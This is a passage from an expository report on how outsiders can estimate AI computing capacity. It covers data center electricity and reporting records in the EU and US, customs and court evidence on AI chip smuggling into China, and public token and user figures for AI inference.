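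Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before negotiating over land, power, water or tax breaks. These agreements can keep the company's name, and sometimes the project's size, out of public discussion until the local government has to vote or issue a permit. After that, how much stays hidden depends on state public records law and on what the developer can withhold as a trade secret. Satellites can still photograph the site once building starts, so at that stage the agreements hide the owner and the plans for later phases better than they hide the capacity already built. Before the land is cleared, satellite images show no sign of the project, and researchers depend on documents that these agreements can delay.

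## What electricity records reveal about computing

A data center with no visible cooling equipment still needs electricity, and a utility usually meters it. Meter readings would help researchers tell when a building starts running and how much of its capacity it uses, which satellite images show poorly. But utilities rarely publish readings for a single customer, so researchers have to work from national and state totals, demand forecasts, filings with regulators and a few official surveys of data centers.

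National statistics are the least specific of these records. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, describes ten regular electricity surveys of companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell power (EIA, 2025). The surveys record how much electricity a utility sold but little about how its customers used it. In September 2026 the EIA forecast that US electricity use would rise 2% that year and again the next. Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reports that the agency attributed the growth to data centers and new manufacturing together.

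Data centers stand out more in some state figures. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) reports that their share of the state's consumption reached about 23% within a decade, and that they account for 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020. These figures still combine AI with web hosting, storage and ordinary cloud computing.

Utilities and grid operators also publish demand forecasts, and some publish lists of customers waiting for a connection. These lists show plans years before construction, but they overstate what developers will build. A developer still choosing a site can apply to several utilities, so a single 300-megawatt project may appear as 900 megawatts across three lists. Other projects shrink or never open. In October 2026 the US Energy Department told federal regulators that it would be useful to track continuously whether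 each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted to charge the right customers for new power plants. Researchers would need the same record to forecast computing capacity from these lists.

Filings with state regulators can be more precise. A utility that wants approval for a substation or a special contract may have to state how much power the customer wants and when. Epoch AI used regulatory filings in its estimate for Amazon's Mississippi site. Filings often give the capacity reserved for the finished campus, which can be far more than the campus uses. Totals for the European Union show how large the gap between capacity and use can be. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives the capacity of EU data centers as 12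 gigawatts in 2025. The research firm Pb7, in *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024*, estimates that they used 57.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, an average of 6.6 gigawatts.

### Estimates of total consumption

The best-known estimate of the world's data center electricity use comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The European Commission cites the IEA's figures of 415 TWh a year, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and a projected 945 TWh by 2030. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) reports a Harvard-led study's estimate that 403 hyperscale data centers in the United States used 82 TWh in the 12 months from May 2024, or 1.8% of national consumption. That is an average of 23 megawatts per site.

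Forecasts for the United States are much higher. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The model, built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiplies planned shipments of computing equipment by the electricity each device is expected to use, then adds simulated electricity use for cooling. Using the result to check an estimate of chip sales would therefore partly mean comparing one shipment estimate with another.

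Cryptocurrency mining is a further complication because it also fills buildings with chips that use a lot of power. Utility Dive reports that the EIA's preliminary estimate put mining at 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use. Miners may have used as much power as all 403 hyperscale sites.

### Europe's reporting scheme

The EU has gone furthest in collecting data from individual sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use, water use and other indicators every year. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) gives the results of the first round of reports, which operators submitted in 2024.

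| Country | Estimated data centers | Data centers that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Six countries with no usable data | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% is only a rough measure of compliance. The assessment took the number of existing sites partly from a voluntary online directory and could not determine how many were large enough to have to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above 500 kilowatts. If the total of 2,199 is right, at least 28% of the sites with a legal duty complied, and the share is higher if many of the sites that did not report are small. The Green Web Foundation wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew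 of no consequences for operators that did not report.

The sites that reported used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours each. Even if all 770 sites used that much, the total would be about 15 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of Pb7's estimate for the following year.

Some of the answers must also be wrong. Average installed IT power was 17.1 megawatts, but average IT energy use was equivalent to only 1.8 megawatts of continuous power, about a tenth as much. The medians, 1.3 and 0.6 megawatts, are much more plausible. A few operators may have entered their capacity in the wrong unit, and the assessment raises the same suspicion about other indicators.

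Outsiders can't look for these mistakes because the Commission publishes only totals and averages for the EU and for each country. The directive required operators to publish their own figures but exempted trade secrets, and the Green Web Foundation reports that operators claim this exemption. They must still send the figures to the Commission, usually through their national government. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association, asked for stronger protection, including deletion of the data within two years. Deletion would have left researchers without a long record to study, even if the access rules later changed.

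Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) finds that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of data collection, which covered 2024. The Netherlands was the first country to publish its data from that round, and the release exposed persistent errors.

Journalists have tried to get the site figures through legal channels. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states and asked the Commission for a sample of the database. The Commission still withholds the figures. The group's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains its complaint to that committee, which reviews whether governments respect the public's right to environmental information.

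Some information on individual sites may appear in 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) describes a proposed rating scheme with a label for each data center above 500 kilowatts. Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels give efficiency ratios instead of actual consumption. A 1-megawatt building and a 1,000-megawatt campus can have the same PUE, so size can't be inferred from the ratio. If the labels include PUE, researchers will at least have one fewer assumption to make when they convert a site's total power into IT power.

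No indicator in the published results separates AI chips from other servers. The 55 reporting sites with more than 10 megawatts of installed power are the most likely to hold large AI clusters, but the results do not identify these sites.

### The American surveys

The United States has no equivalent yet. In March 2026 the EIA began three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that participation was voluntary. Her office reported that the agency would finish the pilots by the end of September and then develop a mandatory national survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). No results or response rates seem to be public.

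On November 27 the EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to start the survey in 2027. Public comments are open until January 26. The EIA had promised a mandatory survey, but it does not state in the notice that answering will be mandatory.

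The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has reason to be careful about procedure. In 2024 it used an emergency authorization to survey cryptocurrency miners. An industry group sued, partly because some questions concerned proprietary data, and the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers.

The new survey's threshold is low enough to include fairly small AI clusters, but the EIA would publish only aggregates. The confidentiality law the EIA cites also restricts survey responses to statistical use, so another agency could not search them for an unreported cluster. Researchers could then test models like the Berkeley one against a measured national total.

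Two other measures would add to the official record. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its existing survey of the power industry. Federal regulators have also approved a registry to which utilities must report customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

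### A voluntary register

A register like the fracking industry's could make data on individual sites public sooner. American oil and gas companies use FracFocus, a public website, to report the chemicals they put into each well. It began in 2011 with 37 companies and now has reports from more than 1,600 on nearly 250,000 wells. *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative* (Gabriel Collins, July 2026) proposes a counterpart called ComputeFocus. Operators would publish each site's electricity and water use every month, along with its cooling type and water source, but would not have to reveal chip counts, customers or workloads. FracFocus costs about $1 million a year to run, which Collins considers affordable for the data center industry.

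Collins wants the register to win public acceptance for data centers, but it would also help measure compute. A site that used 73,000 megawatt-hours in a 730-hour month drew 100 megawatts on average. A series of these monthly figures would show when each phase of a campus began operating, so Epoch AI would not have to guess from photographs, as it did for the last two buildings at Stargate Abilene. The register would not show the type of chip, but knowing the type of cooling would have prevented Epoch AI's worst known error, when it mistook dry cooling units in Wisconsin for cooling towers.

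Collins argues that companies have less to fear from disclosure when their competitors disclose too. FracFocus, a registry of fracking chemicals, supports this only in part, because some companies withheld information as trade secrets and others joined only after state regulators pushed them. An operator that wanted to hide a computing cluster would not join a voluntary registry.

### Would power demand reveal a hidden cluster?

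Some researchers have suggested that governments could find undeclared data centers by looking for unexplained electricity use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work against a state that is trying to hide them. Their example is a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Using Epoch AI's figure for power per chip and adding cooling, the cluster could need as much as 10 megawatts. Even 10 megawatts is well under half of what an average site in the Harvard-led study draws, and only about 0.002% of US electricity use.

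With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, such a cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two months. A developer could also split a larger run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. They think a state would accept the split if it raised the cost by 30%. At the same utilization, and with 30% added to the time, the 20 sites would reach 10^26 operations in about 38 days.

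An operator hiding a cluster of AI chips would not need new buildings. Scher and Thiergart cite Pilz and Heim's estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. If an operator replaced 6 megawatts of ordinary servers at one of these sites with 6 megawatts of AI chips, the site's electricity use would barely change. A state could also avoid the grid by using naval reactors. The US Navy has at least 100, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also expect it to be hard to tell what chips are doing from their pattern of power use when the operator is trying to deceive observers.

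Large computing clusters get easier to hide from electricity records as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, which would cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by three quarters in three years. Measured by rated 8-bit speed, progress from the H100 to Blackwell was slower than that, but a Blackwell cluster equivalent to 5,000 H100s still needs only about 4 megawatts of IT power instead of 7. Developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. If both rates held, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 4 megawatts in two years.

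The same trends weaken fixed reporting thresholds. A cluster just large enough to fall under the 2023 executive order's reporting rule would need about 73 megawatts of IT power with H100s, well above the new American registry's 50-megawatt threshold. With Blackwell chips, it would need about 41 megawatts, or about 50 including cooling at a PUE of 1.2.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, starting at the fewer than 20 plants that make them. Inspecting every data center above 5 megawatts would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks and most of which contain no AI chips. That last point is weaker now than in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to other uses. Epoch AI's figures for December 2026 imply that the world's AI chips have about 34 gigawatts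 of IT power. The IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for all data centers in 2024 works out to an average of 47 gigawatts.

Scher and Thiergart accept that electricity use remains a good way to find the largest sites. Colossus 2 has as much IT power as about 200 of their 6-megawatt clusters, and a utility or a satellite analyst would almost certainly notice it. Whether this is enough depends on the policy's aim. A government concerned with the most capable current models can concentrate on the biggest sites, as long as developers with more compute keep producing better models. If it wants to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, it has to monitor ever smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide and employees can report them. For agreements between rival states, they recommend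 monitoring both buildings and chips, which works only if inspectors can account for the chips already sold and prevent smuggling.

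## Trade records, court cases and estimates of smuggled chips

To account for chips already sold, inspectors would need to know which country each one went to. A legal shipment across a border has a customs declaration that lists the type, value and destination of the goods. Governments publish monthly totals from these declarations, which can show a sudden rise in a country's computer imports but not how many AI chips it received.

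Customs agencies classify goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes that are too broad to identify AI chips. A server with eight H100s normally falls under 8471.50, which also covers email and web servers. Circuit boards that carry GPUs often fall under 8473.30, along with other computer parts, and bare processors fall under 8542.31, along with processors for cars and phones. Counting units doesn't help much, because one unit may be a small server or a rack of 72 GPUs. A jump in the average value per unit is a better sign of AI servers.

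Goods also travel through other countries. In the largest US smuggling case, prosecutors allege that servers assembled in the United States often went to Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia and finally to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Trade statistics would show the first two legs as ordinary trade with Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and the last as AI servers bound for China only if the shipper had declared it honestly. Chips that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia never enter US export figures.

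Customs data have exposed evasion of the sanctions on Russia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis that found $570 million of US chips moving from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million the year before. China had not joined the sanctions, so its exporters had little reason to hide these sales from their own customs service. People who send restricted chips to China through countries that cooperate with the United States have more reason to misdescribe them.

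### Singapore's invoices and Megaspeed's imports

Company accounts can mislead in another way, because they may sort revenue by the customer's billing address. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $130.5 billion and billed 18% of it to customers in Singapore:

$130.5 billion × 0.18 ≈ $23.5 billion

At $28,200 per chip, Epoch AI's central price for an H100, the amount Nvidia billed to Singapore would buy about 830,000 chips. But Nvidia's annual report put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion, which would buy about 93,000. Customers use Singapore offices to handle invoices for equipment that goes elsewhere.

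Grunewald and Fist describe the 18% as exports to Singapore and infer that a reasonable share of the chips was destined for China, since few AI companies have started in Southeast Asia. The 18% is weak evidence for this because it is a billing figure, and an American company that pays its invoices through Singapore would also raise it.

Import figures for a single company are more informative. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000:

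136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for

The imports cost about $33,800 per GPU, so the missing ones were worth about $1.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them were Blackwells and converts the total to 111,000 H100e. The missing GPUs may not all have gone to China, or even left Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. He also said that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to see every box. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anything from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

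### License records the public cannot see

The US government has much better data than the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, receives license applications that name the buyer, the end user, the product, the quantity and the value. It also has records of its decisions and evidence from investigations. For most shipments from the United States, exporters also file a declaration that includes the product's export control classification. Advanced AI chips and servers have their own classifications, so officials can total their declared exports far more precisely than anyone can with the public product codes.

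The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts license applications, license decisions and investigation evidence from freedom of information requests, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Another statute gives export declarations similar protection. Congressional committees can request license records but can't publish confidential ones unless the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a Republican senator was demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told Nvidia.

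Publishing every export license would still leave much of the smuggling hidden. In 2024 and 2025, exporters generally needed no license to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another restricted country. A chip that was legally exported to Malaysia and later moved to China may have no license file.

Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule to close this gap. Owners would have to tell BIS whenever more than 100 controlled items changed location or owner abroad within three months, and give the items' serial numbers. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that shipping companies report to BIS as well. Researchers might never see either set of reports, because BIS could treat them as confidential too.

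### The estimate for 2024

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI puts their 90% interval at about 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had estimated only a 50% chance that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500.

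They offer four kinds of evidence. China has a long record of obtaining restricted US technology, and its developers have strong reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Finally, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual GPU cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings:

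57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 GPUs

Few sellers may have stated how much stock they had. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake, while the largest deals probably never appear online. They use the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

The estimate itself comes from a simulation of two routes into China. On the first, many small vendors each sell a modest number of chips:

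chips per year = vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

Grunewald and Fist use a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, based on their own search and the roughly 70 vendors the *Wall Street Journal* found. They assume each vendor sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips, which gives 117,000 chips a year.

In the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and pass some of them on. The model has one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist give a 75% chance that only the first route operated on a large scale, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

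Sales per vendor affect the estimate most, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of vendors. News reports collected by the researchers suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of their range. With 75 vendors, that comes to 15,000 chips. The researchers extended the range upward because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and might have missed larger operations. That judgment is reasonable, but most of the 140,000-chip estimate depends on it.

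The largest cases made public since then involve bulk purchases by companies in Southeast Asia and look more like the second route. If so, the second route mattered more, at least by 2025, and the simulation gave it too little weight.

### What prosecutors have alleged

The main US prosecutions give specific quantities, though mostly in dollars. The chip counts in the table come from Epoch AI's list of cases, except the one for Greg Lui.

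| Case | Made public | Quantity | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro staff and a broker | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in about three weeks | 80,000 for the full $2.5 billion |
| Greg Lui, EarthMade Computer | October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers | 8,500 |
| Hao Global | 2025 | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | 1,600 |
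| Janford Realtor | 2025 | 400 A100s | 400 |

The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) doesn't give the number of chips Lui allegedly smuggled. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one alleged order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If every server cost that much and held eight GPUs, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 GPUs.

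Singapore has brought a case of its own. In early 2025 it charged three people over servers worth $390 million.

On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case, charging Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, and alleging that the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that two of the three defendants in the new indictment are at large, so a court may never test the evidence against them.

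Detected cases give a minimum for the total number of smuggled chips, but that minimum is reliable only where courts have established the facts. The figure of 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case comes from a plea deal. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors give a minimum for what reached China, but only for three weeks in 2025. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases adds up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, which it calls "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Some allegations may be false, some chips may never have arrived, and most smuggling may go unnoticed.

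The number of detected cases also depends on how much effort officials put into investigations and how long those take. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and can do little inside China. A rise in prosecutions may therefore reflect more enforcement rather than more smuggling. Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but the case became public too late for Epoch AI's April 2026 list. Independent researchers traced Western chips in Russian weapons by examining equipment captured by Ukrainian soldiers, but no comparable source exists for China.

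### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 660,000 H100e, and it reached this figure from two directions. The first starts with the alleged cases:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of diverted servers in the Super Micro case. Using the midpoints of this range and the Megaspeed range, the alleged cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to roughly 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the number of smuggled H100e is about 600,000, close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation.

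Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 80% of smuggled chips are detected. Dividing 150,000 by 80% and by 10% gives about 190,000 and 1.5 million, close to the simulation's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Epoch AI has no direct evidence for this rate and based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

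The second calculation multiplies the number of vendors inside China by sales per vendor, as Grunewald and Fist did, and then adds chips that buyers import without going through the market. It gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two simulations, which produced an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, narrower than the interval from either simulation. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one simulation is often averaged with a low draw from the other. If only one of the two methods is sound, and nobody knows which, the interval should be nearly as wide as those from the separate simulations.

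The table compares Epoch AI's results with CNAS's for 2024 and with those of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and research group, for 2025. The 90% intervals are in parentheses.

| Year and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
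| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of vendors and most of its assumptions about their sales from CNAS. The gap is wider when measured in H100 equivalents because Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

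The December indictment could lower or raise Epoch AI's estimate. Chips linked to Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 90% of the alleged total, and Epoch AI counted the two cases separately because Megaspeed appeared to have different suppliers. If the missing Megaspeed chips were among the Super Micro servers, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e. But the charges also make it more likely that chips bought for Megaspeed reached China, which Epoch AI had considered doubtful. Public evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for 2026.

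### Nvidia's position

In May 2025, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the newest systems were too heavy to carry off unnoticed. After the first Super Micro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether such remarks had influenced its decision to license sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

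Huang changed position at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, conceding that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a long supply chain in which its customers' customers resell equipment. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed but had found no proof that the company smuggled chips, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Prosecutors made their allegations about Megaspeed five days after the hearing. They have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

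Huang gave no number with his admission. Nvidia could produce a better estimate than any outsider, since it inspects some customers' sites and knows what it sold to whom. But Grunewald and Fist point out that US law gives companies a reason not to investigate too closely, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations.

### Smuggled and rented chips in the ownership data

Smuggling distorts estimates of who owns chips, but not of how many exist. Epoch AI's ownership dataset has a category for Chinese companies that covers legal purchases and domestic chips but, according to Epoch AI, excludes smuggled ones. The dataset's charts now show smuggled chips as a separate ownership category, using figures from the smuggling study. Epoch AI does not know how far the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with the companies that buy legally, so the data can't show how many chips any one Chinese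 company has.

These chips must come out of the holdings of the smaller, mostly unnamed owners, who have somewhat more than 3 million H100e. The median smuggling estimate would remove about a fifth of that, and the top of the interval about half. China's total depends just as heavily on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that the country had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up 19% of its computing power at the bottom of the interval and 57% at the top.

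Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips abroad, which US rules generally allow, subject to sanctions screening and limits on use. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports that they do so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI names ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as one of Oracle's AI cloud customers.

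No trade record shows this use. Customs agencies record the server when it enters Malaysia, but no goods cross the border when a developer in Beijing logs in. Statistics on trade in services may include the rental fee, but they combine it with payments for software and other computer services. A rise in Malaysia's server imports could therefore come from local demand, legal rentals to Chinese companies or chips on their way to China. Even the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find at Megaspeed may have been serving Chinese customers.

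## Usage figures and the missing data on inference

Even when outsiders know where a chip is and which company rents it, they usually can't tell whether it is training a model, running an experiment or answering customers' questions. Public data is scarcest for inference, the running of finished models, although inference matters more to compute governance now than when governments wrote the first training thresholds.

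Inference capacity limits how many copies of a model a developer can run. It also affects the quality of the answers, because reasoning models do better when they work longer on each question. Agents work through a task by calling a model repeatedly, which makes inference compute something like a workforce. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. If agents do much of AI research, inference compute will partly determine how soon the next models arrive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan.

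Training is easier to observe than inference because a training run ends and produces one model, and the developer sometimes writes a paper about it. Inference is continuous. It rises and falls with demand, runs at many sites at once, and changes whenever a company swaps in a smaller model or a different chip, usually without an announcement. Hugging Face cites a test in which one open model, GLM-4.6, scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science benchmark depending on which company served it. The companies evidently run the model in very different ways, but they seldom disclose how or on what hardware. Researchers have found that small differences in a model's outputs can identify the type of chip that produced them. This might one day reveal what hardware a service uses, but not how many chips.

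### Users and tokens

User counts are the most common public usage figures. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (三易生活, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion users, but Google counts monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month would count toward Gemini's figure every month but toward ChatGPT's in only about one week out of four.

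A user count also gives the same weight to a person who asks for a recipe and to one who leaves an agent writing software overnight. OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had over 35 million weekly users in September, or about 3% of the total. Outsiders do not know how many tokens these users consume compared with ordinary users, but if each used 33 times as many, they would account for about half of all tokens.

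Token totals come closer to measuring computing. Google and OpenAI both report the rate at which outside developers use their models through an API, the interface that lets software call a model.

| Date | Google's API (tokens a minute) | OpenAI's API (tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 6 billion |
| Early 2026 | 10 billion | 15 billion |
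| April 2026 | 16 billion | not given |
| July 2026 | about 23 billion | not given |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | not given |

The 2023 OpenAI figure comes from Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and the 2025 figure comes from OpenAI (2025). The 15 billion figure is less certain because it comes from Panto, a software vendor's blog. Google's July figure is calculated from Rijo's report that traffic grew 40% in the next three months. Over the year to October 2026, Google's API traffic grew more than fourfold while the Gemini app's users grew by about half, so anyone tracking inference growth by user numbers would have missed most of it.

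These rates leave out a great deal of usage. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes its figure as tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", which excludes the Gemini app and Google Search. OpenAI's rate excludes ChatGPT, its largest product, and probably also the OpenAI models that Microsoft serves to its own cloud customers.

Google has sometimes reported the total number of tokens processed across all its products. In October 2025 the total was 1.3 quadrillion a month, up from 980 trillion in June. The API handled 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, which was less than a quarter of the total. A year later the API alone handled about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

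The Decoder objects that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort, not how much people use or benefit from its products. Researchers estimating compute would want a measure of effort, but tokens are a poor one, because a small model may need a hundredth of the arithmetic per token that a large one needs. Input and output tokens also differ, because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write the answer one token at a time. If many requests begin with the same long document, the operator can store the work done on it and reuse it with almost no extra computation. Google's total does not separate tokens by model size, by input and output, or by whether stored work was reused.

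People sometimes introduce errors when they repeat usage figures. In one post, the investor Tunguz converts 10 billion tokens a minute into an "annualized" rate of over 430 trillion, which is the total for one month. Tunguz also compares Google's nearly 350 customers with more than 100 billion tokens each to Microsoft's more than 250 customers on course for over 1 trillion a year, and calls Microsoft's threshold ten times higher. That is true only if Google's figure also covers a year. If it covers a month, the thresholds are nearly equal.

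Anthropic does not seem to publish a token total, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. According to Sacra, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's recent list prices range from $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. If every token had sold at the top price, the total would be 58 trillion a month, and at the bottom price it would be 1.5 quadrillion. Neither extreme is realistic, and discounts for reused input could push the total higher. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) argues that US securities regulators should demand more operating data. It notes that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company does not break this down by marketplace.

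### Marketplaces and developers' own studies

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. It is one of the few places where outsiders can compare rival companies' models on the same measure. In the week to August 18, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ninth. Sacra notes that OpenRouter cautions that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

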